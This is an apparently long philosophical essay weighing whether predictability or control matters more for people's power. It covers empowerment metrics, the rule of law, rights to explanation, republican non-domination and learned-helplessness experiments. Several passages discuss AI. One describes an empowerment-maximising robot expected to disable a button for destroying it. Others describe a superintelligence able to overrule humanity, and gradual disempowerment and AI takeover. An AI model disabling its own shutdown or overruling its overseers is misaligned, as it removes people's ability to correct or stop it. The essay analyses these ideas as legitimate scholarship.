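A count of bits does not depend on what a choice is about, so deciding whether a lamp is on counts as much as deciding whether to leave a country. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this from the start. They describe a creature living in total darkness that can produce a flash visible to its own eyes, and note that it scores higher on the measure if it keeps both the flash and the eyes, whether or not they are useful.

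Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give an example in which an assistant that maximises empowerment in bits leaves a person unable to reach any goal. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to reach one, and the assistant can offer one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that have nothing to do with the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. The second interface lets the person reach any of the four goals for certain. They can do so at the first, second or third step, or not at all, which gives 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. The assistant would therefore choose the switches, and adding more of them would raise that interface's score without helping the person reach a goal.

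The right interface would score highest on Heitzig and Potham's measure here, but only because the list of goals leaves out the switches. Someone has to write that list, and if it includes a separate goal for every shade of wallpaper, a person who can redecorate will appear very powerful. A robot that can influence the list can also raise its score without helping anyone. All goals count equally, so being able to rent a flat adds no more than being able to choose the colour of the front door.

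The time horizon also matters. Salge and Polani admit that a robot looking only a few steps ahead would oppose restrictions that benefit people later, such as environmental laws. Looking further ahead would help in principle, but the calculation quickly becomes harder.

A score for one person also omits everyone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows how an assistant can harm a bystander while helping its user. The bystander's actions lead to different futures before the assistant arrives, but all lead to the same one afterwards. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment in bits measurably reduced a bystander's in 27% to 56% of computer-generated environments. A system that adds bits for its user can therefore take them from its subjects. Heitzig and Potham add up people's power, giving extra weight to those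 with the least. If this weighting is strong enough, no gain to one person can make up for another losing their last bit.

None of these scores directly measures who can take the options away. Suppose a tenant has a heating dial with eight settings, and the landlord can lock it remotely. If the landlord locks it on one day in ten, and the tenant can see when, the tenant has 3 bits on nine days and 0 on the tenth, for an average of 2.7. If the landlord could lock it but never does, the tenant has the full 3 bits, the same as someone who owns the dial, because the calculation includes the chance of interference but not the landlord's ability to interfere.

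The same problem arises with a robot whose purpose is to give people options. Heitzig and Potham expect that their robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button for destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive people of its help. By Heitzig and Potham's measure, people would have more power without the button, but they would have lost the means to get rid of the robot if they disagreed.

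## The argument that predictability matters most

Few people will ever have a say in how banks score loan applications or how a tax office chooses which returns to audit. The argument for putting predictability first starts from this fact:

1. To carry out plans that take months or years, people need stable expectations about the systems that affect them.
2. Hardly anyone can control the large systems they live among.
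3. So what chiefly decides people's power is whether they can foresee what those systems will do and plan around it.

The main ideas come from an older debate about the *rule of law*, the ideal that people in authority should follow established public rules rather than decide as they please.

### Rules announced in advance

John Locke wrote in 1689 that governments should rule by "established standing Laws" rather than "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) explains that Locke's central worry was unpredictability. People who live under a ruler's sudden decisions don't know what they can rely on.

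In *The Road to Serfdom*, the economist Hayek (1944) argued that individuals are best placed to make their own plans, because only they fully know their circumstances, but that they need to predict what the state will do in order to plan. He therefore wanted governments to follow rules "fixed and announced beforehand". He compared such rules to signposts, which help travellers wherever they are going, whereas an order tells them which road to take. Hayek was arguing against central economic planning. Even well-meaning officials who decide how many pigs farmers should raise have to respond to the circumstances of the moment, so nobody can foresee their decisions.

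Hayek also thought that the content of a rule often matters less than whether it applies without exceptions. For example, it doesn't matter whether everyone drives on the left or the right, as long as they all do the same. But this example makes the claim look more general than it is, because loan applicants, unlike drivers, care a great deal about which rule is chosen. A lending rule that refuses all tenants is as predictable as one that refuses all homeowners, but a tenant would much prefer the second.

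Hayek did limit the content of general rules. A rule must not aim to help or harm particular people, and ideally its makers can't foresee whom it will help. Credit scoring doesn't easily fit this ideal, because a lender can test a new formula on its existing records and see who would gain and lose before adopting it. Applicants might be able to predict their scores perfectly even if the lender chose the formula to exclude particular people.

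In 1964, the legal philosopher Lon Fuller set out the ideal of the rule of law as a list of requirements. Rules should be general, public, clear, consistent and stable. They should apply only to future conduct, people should be able to obey them, and officials should apply them as announced. Most of these requirements help people foresee how officials will treat them. The requirement that people be able to obey is an exception, because a law that is impossible to obey, such as one ordering adults to grow taller, could still be predictable.

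Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, held that the basic idea of the rule of law is that law must be "capable of guiding behaviour" (quoted in *A Conversation on the Rule of Law*, 2025). Raz insisted on keeping this ideal separate from democracy, human rights and social justice, and compared it to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for whatever the owner wants to cut. So a harsh law can meet the ideal. Suppose a government announces a curfew a month ahead and enforces it every night at nine. People can plan around this curfew more easily than around one that the police enforce when they feel like it. They can move dinner to six, but they still can't work a night shift.

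Raz later argued that the rule of law requires more than guidance. *Lost Virtue* (2018), a blog post about this later account, quotes him as requiring governments to promote the interests of the people they govern rather than their own. A government that was honestly mistaken about those interests would not violate the rule of law, though, so it could still impose a harmful curfew in good faith.

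More predictability can also be worse for the people subject to a rule. *The Rule of Law and its Limits* warns that legalism can be excessive. If a benefits office rejects every late form, claimants can predict the outcome. If its staff can excuse lateness, the outcome is less certain, but a claimant who missed the deadline because they were in hospital may get paid.

### The right to explanation

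*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) applies similar reasoning to algorithms and bureaucracies. The paper opens with Josef K., the character in Franz Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without telling him the charge. In a real case, Washington, D.C., introduced a complex, proprietary model in 2009 to rate its teachers and help decide whom to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to explain why.

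Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to an explanation when an institution they can't avoid makes decisions that seriously affect their lives. She bases this right on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", which includes two rather different abilities.

One kind of empowerment is the ability to reach one's goals by conforming to known rules, which requires prediction. A teacher who knows what a rating model counts can work on those things, provided the model still counts them at the next assessment. The other kind is the ability to represent one's interests to the people who make the rules, which requires some influence. Being able to predict their own rating exactly would not give a teacher any more say in whether the model measures good teaching.

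Explanations help people predict and influence decisions, but explanations alone don't give people influence. Vredenburgh gives the example of US government agencies, which publish proposed rules, explain their reasons and invite comments. If an agency asked the public only whether internet providers should treat all data equally, many people wouldn't know enough to give a useful answer. Knowing the agency's reasons would help them write better comments, but the agency could still ignore those comments.

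Vredenburgh also includes accountability, the ability to get mistakes corrected, which draws on both prediction and influence. To detect welfare overpayments, the Australian government used an algorithm that spread each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A\$26,000 in six months of seasonal work, then claims benefits for six months with no income. Spread over 26 fortnights, their pay comes to A\$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have been earning while they claimed. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could recognise this mistake without knowing how the system had handled their own case. But they also needed someone to correct it. As Vredenburgh says, people need an appeals process to overturn a decision, and enough explanation to know whether to appeal.

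This complicates the first premise. Vredenburgh points out that long-term plans are rational only if one can be reasonably confident of getting mistakes corrected. People may therefore need some influence over decisions to form stable expectations. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, for example, lost a job at the Red Cross because a background check confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. Knowing the employer's rules would not have helped her foresee this. After she discovered the mistake, the company that ran the check said it couldn't change the sources of its data, so she could predict that its next instant report would also be wrong but could do nothing to stop it.

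European law gives people some of each ability. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people subject to certain automated decisions express their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision. Neither law gives a rejected applicant a say in the lender's criteria.

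### One applicant and three scores

An invented case shows how much foresight alone is worth. Someone applies for a loan to buy a van so they can leave their job and start a delivery business. They have to give notice at work before the lender decides. Compared with staying, quitting will leave them €6,000 better off after a year if they get the loan and €4,000 worse off if the lender refuses. Their score is currently just below the lender's cut-off.

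Suppose first that the score is secret, and the applicant knows only that the lender approves about half of people in their position. Their expected gain in euros from quitting is

$$0.5 \times 6{,}000 - 0.5 \times 4{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

so they quit. The lender refuses, and they lose €4,000.

Now suppose the lender publishes the formula. The applicant sees that they fall short because they are using more than half of their credit card limit. They sell some belongings at a loss of €500 to pay down the card, get the loan and end up €5,500 ahead.

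Finally, suppose the lender publishes a formula based on where applicants were born and grew up. The applicant can work out that this lender will refuse them now and every year after, so they keep their job.

| The score | What the applicant does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Quits, but gets no loan | −€4,000 |
| Published, based on traits they can't change | Stays in the job | €0 |
| Published, based on things they can change | Pays down the card, quits and gets the loan | €5,500 |

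The published score saves the applicant €4,000 even when they can't change it. Being able to change the result is worth another €5,500. These figures support the argument that predictability matters, but not that it matters most.

The split also depends on what the applicant would have done without the information. If quitting and not getting the loan would cost them €8,000 instead of €4,000, they would lose €1,000 on average by quitting under the secret score, so they would stay in the job anyway. Publishing a formula based on their birthplace would then save them only the trouble of applying. The whole €5,500 would depend on being able to change their score.

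Foreseeing a refusal from one lender is more useful when other lenders use different criteria, because the applicant can try another. If every lender uses the same formula, the applicant learns only that they should stop applying. Vredenburgh notes that a variety of scoring models makes a personalised explanation of any one of them less important.

A formula doesn't show which traits a person can change. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that lenders don't know how the factors in a model correspond to actions in an applicant's life, or how this varies between people. Paying down a credit card is easy for someone with savings but may be impossible for someone without them. A homeowner can usually choose to stay at one address for three years, but a tenant may have to leave when the landlord sells.

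Pamuk argues in *Beyond Transparency* that telling people exactly what to change gives them more power to reach their goals, but also gives the decision-maker more power over them. Pamuk imagines a child protection system that tells parents to stop drinking or move house if they want their child back. The parents would have little choice but to obey, without knowing whether the advice made sense or what other changes might have been enough. The applicant with the credit card is in a milder version of this position. They can get the van, but they reorganised their finances to satisfy a lender's formula.

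### When people game the rule

Predictable rules are also easier to game, as with the borrowers who get a higher card limit just to improve their score. If enough people game the rules, they can undermine the stability that the first premise requires.

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for loans. Half of them use less than half of their card limit, and 90% of this group would repay. Only 60% of the others would. The lender publishes a rule that it approves everyone in the first group. Half of the second group then get higher limits and qualify, but are no more likely to repay than before. The lender now approves 750 people, and the share who repay is

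$$\frac{0.9 \times 500 + 0.6 \times 250}{750} = 0.8.$$

If the lender needs 85% of borrowers to repay, it has to change the rule. The change also hurts applicants who never gamed the rule but had planned on it lasting.

Vredenburgh's answer is to tell people what causes the outcome the decision-maker cares about, rather than which indicators it uses. A university that knows what improves its students' welfare can work on that, instead of building a gym that may not help them just because a ranking counts sports facilities. Similarly, a lender can explain which habits help people repay. This works well if the score rewards those habits, but otherwise an applicant who follows the advice may still be refused.

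### The cost in accuracy

In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Carlo Ludovico Cordasco and Carissa Véliz object to basing a right to explanation on self-advocacy. They argue that an explanation can serve self-advocacy only if it is reliable, meaning that it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning that others can check it. They say both requirements conflict with accuracy in "open-ended" decisions, where the decision-maker has to discover the right criteria and can't set them in advance.

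Hiring someone for a new kind of job may be open-ended, unlike marking a multiple-choice exam, where the examiner has an answer key. An interviewer might realise halfway through that a candidate's years of running a small theatre are what the job needs. If the firm had to announce criteria that anyone could check and then stick to them, the interviewer would have to ignore this experience. Cordasco and Véliz think AI systems face a similar trade-off. Requiring detailed explanations everywhere would make decisions worse, so they conclude that the interest in self-advocacy can't by itself justify a general right to them. They accept that decision-makers sometimes owe such explanations for reasons of legality, fairness and trust.

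Their argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants every important decision to be predictable. People want good decisions as well as foreseeable ones, and lenders using a less accurate credit score turn away more applicants who would have repaid. But the argument doesn't apply equally to all decisions. Lending falls somewhere between the exam and the new job, because lenders know they are looking for repayment but have to discover which facts predict it. Germany's new credit score, with its twelve published criteria, shows that a credit bureau can fix these facts in advance, but not how much accuracy the score loses as a result.

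Vredenburgh suggests a compromise: institutions could decide with a complex model and explain the decisions with simpler, approximate rules. This preserves accuracy, but makes the explanation less reliable for people whose cases the simple rules get wrong. For high-stakes decisions that distribute harms or entitlements, Vredenburgh would go further and prohibit opaque procedures that give people no chance to understand how to conform to them. US law takes roughly this approach to credit by requiring lenders to give their main reasons for every refusal.

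Other philosophers disagree about how much explanation people are owed. Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases there is no such right. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) defends explainability, and holds that people supported by an opaque AI system can still explain their decisions, provided that the system doesn't largely replace their own decision-making.

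To plan around an algorithm's decisions, people may only need to know what a good decision would be. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that understanding why a decision is correct helps people plan better than seeing the algorithm's inner workings. This is similar to predicting a chess engine's moves from its goal. An applicant who can easily afford a loan can expect a competent lender to approve it, however the lender's model works. But this method fails when the system makes a mistake, and applicants most need to anticipate or challenge mistaken decisions.

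### Understanding a decision one can't change

Information can matter to people even if they can't use it. Some philosophers distinguish *practical agency*, which includes acting on one's plans and values, from *cognitive agency*, which is the ability to understand and evaluate important parts of one's life. A person has a claim to information on practical grounds if a system has limited what they can do in an important part of life and the information would help them correct or reduce the effects. A claim on cognitive grounds requires only high stakes. Both claims are stronger if the system is supposed to judge people by things they are responsible for, such as a criminal record.

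Carmen Arroyo's case shows the difference. After an accident in 2015 left her son Mikhail unable to walk, speak or look after himself, she wanted him to move into her apartment. The building's manager ordered an automated background check, which reported a disqualifying criminal record but gave no date, offence or outcome. The manager turned Mikhail down, though he had never been convicted of a crime. Carmen Arroyo eventually learned the reason, but too late to help her get him home. On the cognitive view, she still had a claim to know, because without the facts she couldn't judge for herself what had happened or whom to blame.

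The reasoning draws on the point that a lie told to spare a friend's feelings prevents the friend from understanding their own situation, even if it doesn't change anything the friend does. Withholding important information can have the same effect. *Explanation and agency* (Jongepier and Keymolen, 2022) also bases a right to explanation on people's ability to deliberate, and holds that this right applies equally whether a human or a machine made the decision.

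These are good reasons to explain a decision, but they don't support the claim that people's power comes mainly from predictability. An explanation given after a decision can't help someone foresee that decision. And if the person can't act on the explanation, it improves their understanding without increasing what they can bring about. They may gain some power later if the explanation helps them campaign against the system, or helps voters decide whether to allow it.

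### Does a lack of control make predictability more important?

The second premise is mostly true of individuals, since no single borrower can rewrite a bank's formula. But groups can sometimes use elections, consumer organisations or strikes to change a system that none of their members controls, and one person can do so through a court. The Austrian customer who was refused a €10 phone contract obtained a ruling that credit firms across the EU must take into account.

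Even if nobody could do any of this, it would not follow that predictability matters most. Prisoners can't unlock their doors, so knowing when to expect meals and visits may do much to make their week bearable rather than miserable. But it would be odd to infer that the visiting timetable gives a prisoner more power than the key would. The argument shows that foresight is often the best improvement available to people without control, not that control would be worth less to them if they could get it.

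Availability is still relevant when a government or a company chooses a reform, because a reform can give many people predictability more easily than control. If a million applicants could vote on a lender's formula, each would have almost no influence on the result, and those who lost would still be subject to it. If the lender published the formula instead, every applicant could use it the same day to predict the lender's decisions.

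## The argument that control matters most

A published lending formula helps loan applicants only until the lender rewrites it. People who put control first think the applicants are in a weak position even if the lender never rewrites the formula, because it could. The best-developed argument for this view comes from *republicanism*, a tradition of political thought that began in ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party. Its most prominent defender today is the philosopher Philip Pettit.

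### The kindly master

Republicans often begin with a slave whose kind master has always let the slave do as they like. The slave knows the master well and can foresee that this will continue. Republicans hold that the slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere at will, so everything the slave does depends on the master's permission. They call this *domination*, which means being exposed to another's uncontrolled power to interfere, whether or not the other person uses it.

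Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives a modern example. An employer has the power to fire employees for speaking out about politics, but lets them say what they like at election time. The employees can speak only because the employer is willing to let them.

According to the republican argument, people are free to make a choice only if nobody else can interfere with it at will. Predicting that someone won't interfere doesn't remove their power to do so. A slave, for example, can predict the master almost perfectly but has no control over what the master does. Likewise, a person who can foresee what a system will do is still unfree if someone else can change it whenever they like. This would apply to a passenger who relies on the 8:14 train, if the operator can cancel it at will, and to an applicant who has learned a credit formula that its owner can replace.

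In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit defends the first step by comparing it with two older views. Hobbes thought that an obstacle makes people unfree only if it stops them from doing what they want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then become free by learning to enjoy prison. For Berlin, people are free if every door is open, including those they don't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper, because anyone who could shut the doors would ultimately be in charge.

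Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to their drinks cabinet, asking the friend to return it only after 24 hours' notice. This isn't domination, because the friend restricts the drinker on the drinker's own terms. It would be domination if the friend imposed the same delay out of concern for the drinker's health. The drinker can predict the delay exactly in both cases, but controls its terms only in the first.

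Pettit objects most to powers of this kind when they threaten "basic liberties", such as moving home, making contracts and communicating with others. People need enough protection in these choices to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. An automated check that can keep someone out of a flat affects a basic liberty, but a company's power to move the buttons in an app probably doesn't.

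Some of the harm in depending on others comes from the difficulty of predicting them far ahead. Suppose an operator has a 95% chance of keeping the 8:14 from one year to the next. A passenger can be nearly certain of tomorrow's train, but the chance that it will outlast a thirty-year mortgage on a house near the station is

$$0.95^{30} \approx 0.21.$$

Someone who puts predictability first can accept all of this and attribute the passenger's problem to a lack of long-range predictability. The republican claim is stronger, because under it the slave would be unfree even if the chance of interference were zero every year.

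Whether the slave also lacks *power* depends on how one measures it. A reliably kind master does not reduce the slave's power if power is what people can expect to achieve. But Oberman defines power as what people can guarantee whatever anyone else decides, and by that definition the slave has almost none.

### What makes power arbitrary

States interfere with people all the time, by taxing them for example, and republicans don't think that every state dominates its citizens. They object only to *arbitrary* power, but disagree about what makes power arbitrary. *Domination* (2018), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes three positions:

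- *Unconstrained by rules.* Frank Lovett holds that power is arbitrary if public, reliably enforced rules or procedures don't constrain it.
- *Uncontrolled by those subject to it.* Pettit's later work says that power is arbitrary if the people under it don't control how others use it.
- *Not forced to track their interests.* This was Pettit's earlier view, and Samuel Arnold and John Harris still defend a version of it.

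Suppose the law makes every landlord use one published formula, which rejects anyone who has missed a rent payment in the past ten years, and the courts enforce this strictly. On Lovett's view, a landlord who applies the formula doesn't dominate applicants, however harsh the formula is, because the landlord has no discretion. On Pettit's later view, it matters whether the applicants share control over the law. For Arnold and Harris, it matters whether something forces the lawmakers to serve the public's interests, including tenants' interests.

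Lovett (2012), in *What counts as arbitrary power?*, argues that arbitrariness is a matter of procedure rather than substance. This view makes predictability relevant again, because people can use public, enforced rules to foresee what the powerful will do. In one example, a dominant group agrees to write down its privileges and let independent judges enforce them, since the rules will favour the group anyway. Lovett thinks this reduces domination. At one stage Lovett even accepted that apartheid might have ceased to be domination if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, although it would still have been oppressive.

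But predictability isn't enough even for Lovett. The slave can predict what the kindly master will do from his character, but no rule stops the master from behaving differently. Rules can also restrain the people who apply them without restraining those who write them. Under apartheid, a law could limit what a white official did to a black South African, but only white South Africans had a say in the law. Like the slave, black South Africans would still have had no way to stop the people who ruled them. Lovett can reply that this is a different injustice from domination, but black South Africans' complaint is still about a lack of control, which better predictions would not give them.

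In the 2026 paper, Pettit separates three powers that a state might have: to stop people from leaving, to treat individuals differently at will, and to choose the laws that apply to everyone. Requiring officials to follow general rules mainly limits the power to treat individuals differently. A credit bureau can have similar powers. If it has to score everyone by one published formula, it can't single anyone out, but it can still choose the formula. Applicants also can't avoid the bureau if every lender uses it.

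The other two positions also have problems. Lovett objects that if domination means failing to serve the public's interests, complaining about domination is just complaining about bad policy. And people disagree about what those interests are. Pettit's later view needs an explanation of how millions of people can control one state.

### Does it matter how likely interference is?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the claim that the kindly master's mere ability to interfere makes the slave unfree. Kramer (2010) says in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* that a person is free to do something if and only if they can do it. Their overall freedom depends on everything they could do, including which actions they could combine. On this view, a power to interfere reduces freedom in proportion to how likely its holder is to use it, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away very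 little freedom. Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who could overpower the neighbours but never will, and it seems odd to say that the giant makes them unfree.

This reply is about how likely interference is, although it may seem to favour predictability. If a master takes a slave's wages every Friday, the slave can predict the loss perfectly, but Carter and Kramer would still say that it makes the slave less free.

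Pettit objects that if freedom simply rises as interference becomes less likely, a slave could become freer by flattering the master, yet you can't make yourself free by "cozying up to the powerful". Counting combinations of actions helps to answer this objection. Suppose an employer would fire 20% of people who speak out about politics, but only 1% of those who also flatter the boss. A worker who starts flattering raises their chance of speaking out and keeping their job from 80% to 99%. But they could have flattered the boss all along, and their chance of keeping the job if they speak out *without* flattery is still 80%. So the worker has made better use of their existing freedom without becoming freer.

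Pettit has another answer, which the 2026 paper develops. It distinguishes what is possible *for* an existing agent from the possibility *that* someone will gain a power they don't have. A landlord who can already evict a tenant at will has power over the tenant, but a stranger who might buy the building next year doesn't. The tenant should worry about the stranger only as far as the purchase is likely. The tenant should also worry about how likely the landlord is to evict them, but however unlikely that is, they still have a complaint about being under the landlord's power.

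One test of this answer is Ian Shapiro's example of a playground bully who could beat any of the smaller children but is known to attack only black children. The white children can predict that the bully will leave them alone. Pettit can agree that the black children are worse off, because they face likely attacks as well as the bully's power. It is less clear that the white children have a complaint of their own.

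Gerald Gaus imagines a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby during the 1990s. Gaus finds it absurd to say that people who had never heard of the general became freer when he gave up the missiles. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* accepts that they did become freer and treats such cases as evidence of gaps in the institutions that should protect people. A company that could remotely disable every car it had sold would be in a similar position to the general, however well it behaved.

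The two sides disagree less in practice than in philosophy, because a law that bars the company from disabling cars whenever it likes both limits its power and makes it less likely to disable them. They still disagree about cases where someone has real power but is almost certain not to use it. Neither example settles whether being under that power is bad in itself.

### Who checks the checkers?

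If people need outside controls on anyone with power over them, they also need controls on whoever operates those controls. A regulator can stop a railway from cancelling trains at will, a parliament can overrule the regulator, and voters can replace the parliament. But then the voters as a group have power over each individual voter.

Simpson argues that this makes republican freedom impossible. The argument relies on what Simpson calls the "Externally Controlled Will Requirement". Under this requirement, a power to interfere is dominating unless something outside its holder's own will controls it. The holder's kindness and moral conviction don't count as outside control, because if they did, a kindly master's slave would be free.

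Simpson then imagines three masters and a slave. No master could overpower the slave alone, but any two could together. If one wants to attack and the other two refuse, the slave's safety depends on the two who refuse. Even if all three are kind, only their goodwill holds them back, so Simpson concludes that they dominate the slave as a group.

The same reasoning applies to a young Dalit, a member of the caste group once called "untouchable", who draws water from a village well. He carries a knife and could fight off any one attacker. The other villagers now all reject the caste system, but only their convictions stop them from attacking him together. If the requirement is right, they still dominate him, and everyone who lives among other people is dominated in the same way. Simpson therefore rejects the requirement and argues that people's freedom depends partly on the virtue of their fellow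 citizens.

Pettit replies that a group can dominate someone only if it is able to act as a group. Hostile racists who fill a café dominate a customer they could throw out if each knows that the others would back them, but people who merely might join forces don't dominate anyone. Pettit also describes the citizens who keep a state in check as a team with a limited set of plans, such as voting, protesting and going to court. Drivers similarly cooperate to avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but this doesn't give them a plan for attacking cyclists together.

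This is a good answer to the claim that any crowd dominates everyone in it. It is less convincing when a majority has a ready-made plan it can use against a minority, such as voting for a party that promises to persecute them. A constitution that forbids the persecution protects the minority only if enough people uphold it.

Control over a shared system may also require a good deal of predictability about other people. The members of Pettit's team play their part because they expect the others to do the same. If citizens couldn't foresee whether others would vote, protest or respect a court's ruling, they would find it very hard to control their government together.

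### Can a machine dominate anyone?

For Pettit, only an agent can dominate someone, so a flood can ruin a person's plans without dominating that person. The agent must be able to interfere more or less at will, and must know that it can. By this standard, a credit formula doesn't dominate an applicant, though the company that owns the formula may.

*Freedom in the Digital Age* makes this kind of argument about AI in sectors such as healthcare, holding that developers dominate both the users of their systems and the people those systems affect indirectly. It attributes this to who gets to make decisions, the systems' technical limitations, and social structures that empower developers. An automated system can also protect people from the power of individual employees. When a program replaces a bank clerk, applicants no longer have to worry about whether the clerk likes them, but whoever sets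 the program's rules has power over every applicant.

Some philosophers think social structures can dominate people even when no one in particular dominates them. *Domination* mentions software that sets warehouse and delivery workers' schedules and can cut their hours or fire them. The workers usually can't contest its decisions. Republicans like Pettit would say the employer dominates the workers *through* the software. This seems right as long as the employer can change the software's targets or overrule a dismissal.

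More capable AI systems might be agents themselves. Pettit defines an agent as a system that can reliably pursue a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of its surroundings. Software that plans a trip and rebooks it when a flight is cancelled seems to meet this definition, but to dominate someone, it would also need to know about its power over them. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) proposes related tests for free will: intentional agency, alternative possibilities and causal control over one's actions. It argues that free will in AI is less far-fetched than people might expect, but doesn't try to settle whether any current system has it.

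Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies the case of the kindly master to a future AI far more intelligent than people. Sparrow argues that the AI would dominate people as long as it could harm them if it wanted to, even if it were certain never to turn against humanity. It might not dominate them if its design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. But Sparrow doubts that such a system would be an agent, or that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence. So even if people could predict with perfect accuracy that the AI will never harm them, whether they are free would depend on *why* the prediction is true.

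In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Luck responds that domination may sometimes be worth accepting. Sparrow's reasoning would also give people a reason to hope that there is no God, since even a perfectly good God could interfere with them at will. Luck imagines that luxury corrupts humanity, which sets out to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten it. An AI that could overrule people would stop them, and Luck thinks this future is better than one in which the AI couldn't. The example shows that avoiding domination can conflict with other things that matter, but it doesn't show that people under such an AI would be free, or that anyone could build one with good enough judgment.

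### A loss that people can foresee

People could also lose control without anyone seizing it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even incremental improvements in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and states. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because the systems depend on them. A government that relies on taxes from workers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy and willing to work. If AI replaces human labour and thinking, people could lose both kinds of influence.

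Workers might foresee losing their bargaining power to AI and still be unable to prevent it. Suppose AI does 10% of a country's work this year, and its share rises by ten percentage points every year. A general strike would stop 90% of production now, but only 10% in eight years. Workers who know the schedule can predict exactly how their bargaining power will shrink. That forecast is very useful if they can organise in the first few years, but otherwise they learn from it only when they will become powerless.

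People therefore need the forecast while they still have some control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that people may be able to deal with such problems as they emerge. Its author guesses that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The reply also argues that handing decisions to an AI that shares people's goals could increase their effective control, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent.

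That could be true of control over outcomes, at least while the AI still shares people's goals. But if people have given up the means to take decisions back, they can't correct the AI when its goals diverge from theirs.

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, helps to separate the kinds of loss involved. As Chin and colleagues summarise the paper, AI systems could disempower people in three ways:

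- *Domination.* AI systems actively exercise power over people. This is narrower than Pettit's use of the word, since Pettit's dominator may never act.
- *Incapacitation.* AI systems undermine people's power to get desirable things.
- *Disenfranchisement.* AI systems play the key role in deciding humanity's future.

People could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated if AI systems made all the important decisions and kept everyone comfortable. Foresight is more useful against incapacitation than against disenfranchisement. Someone who expects to lose their job can save money or learn another trade, but even a perfect forecast of AI systems' decisions doesn't give people a say in them.

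When nobody intends a loss, it can be hard to say who has wronged the people affected. Pettit discusses a similar problem, in which a new technology makes people's hard-earned skills redundant. The workers may have nobody to blame, but they can still complain to the state, because it can help them. Gradual disempowerment would be worse in this respect, because the state itself might have stopped responding to people.

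### Control over what, and over whom?

Nyholm (2022) questions the assumption that having control is always good and losing it is always bad. Chin and colleagues report that Nyholm considers self-control usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, bad. Some forms of control over AI systems might therefore be bad too. Vacek (2023) replies that limited but considerable control over AI systems is desirable.

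Nyholm's objection is strongest if AI systems count as "others" in a moral sense. But ordinary software raises a related problem, because control over a system can bring power over people, as when an employer installs electronic surveillance. Anyone who argues for control therefore has to say who should have it. On the republican view, it should be the people subject to that power.

No individual can control most shared systems, such as a lender's formula, which is a difficulty for this argument. *Domination* makes the same point about states, which the vast majority of citizens don't control in any meaningful way.

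Pettit responds that people can share control equally, under what he calls the "tough-luck test". If a state decides to build a prison near someone's home, that person should have good reason to think the decision was just bad luck, meaning that the system, working properly, would have produced it even if no official had been hostile to them. Passengers could have similar protection if the operator had to follow a fair procedure, answer objections and accept a court's review before dropping a train.

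This would give each passenger very little ability to keep the 8:14. It would mainly stop the operator from dropping the train on a whim or to punish a town. So the republican argument gives people a reason to want checks on whoever controls a system, but not a reason to want control themselves. They would be equally free of domination if nobody could change the system at all, just as nobody can change the tides at a fishing village.

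## Experiments that separate predictability from control

The kindly master's slave can predict everything the master does and control none of it. Psychologists have tried to create milder versions of this situation in the laboratory, using loud noises, electric shocks and boring chores, to find out how prediction and control each affect people and animals. Some studies measured mood or stress, and others measured performance on a later task, preferences, or how much control people felt they had. A result for one measure may not hold for another.

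### Why control usually brings prediction

Suppose two people hear the same series of noises through headphones. One has a button that stops each noise for both of them, and the other has a button that does nothing. Because both hear the same noise, it can't explain any later difference in their behavior. But the first person also knows when each noise will end, since pressing the button ends it, while the second can only wait. The comparison therefore shows only the combined effect of control and prediction.

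*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes a 1967 experiment in which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier compared three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end each electric shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Each dog in the second group got the same shocks as a partner in the first, but its panel had no effect. The third group got no shocks. A day later, all the dogs had to learn to escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. The first and third groups learned easily, but six of the eight dogs in the second group never escaped. Seligman and Maier concluded that these dogs had learned that nothing they did made a difference and had stopped trying, which they called *learned helplessness*.

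They defined control by comparing two probabilities. An animal or a person has control over an outcome if there is some act for which

$$P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{act}) \neq P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{no act}).$$

For example, someone has some control over a noise if it stops within five seconds 50% of the time when they press a button and 20% of the time when they don't. The definition doesn't require them to know what will happen on any one occasion, but someone who has noticed the difference can use it to make predictions. Seligman admitted in 1975 that "when control is present, prediction is as well" (quoted in Cramer and Perreault, 2006, *Effects of Predictability, Actual Controllability, and Awareness of Choice*).

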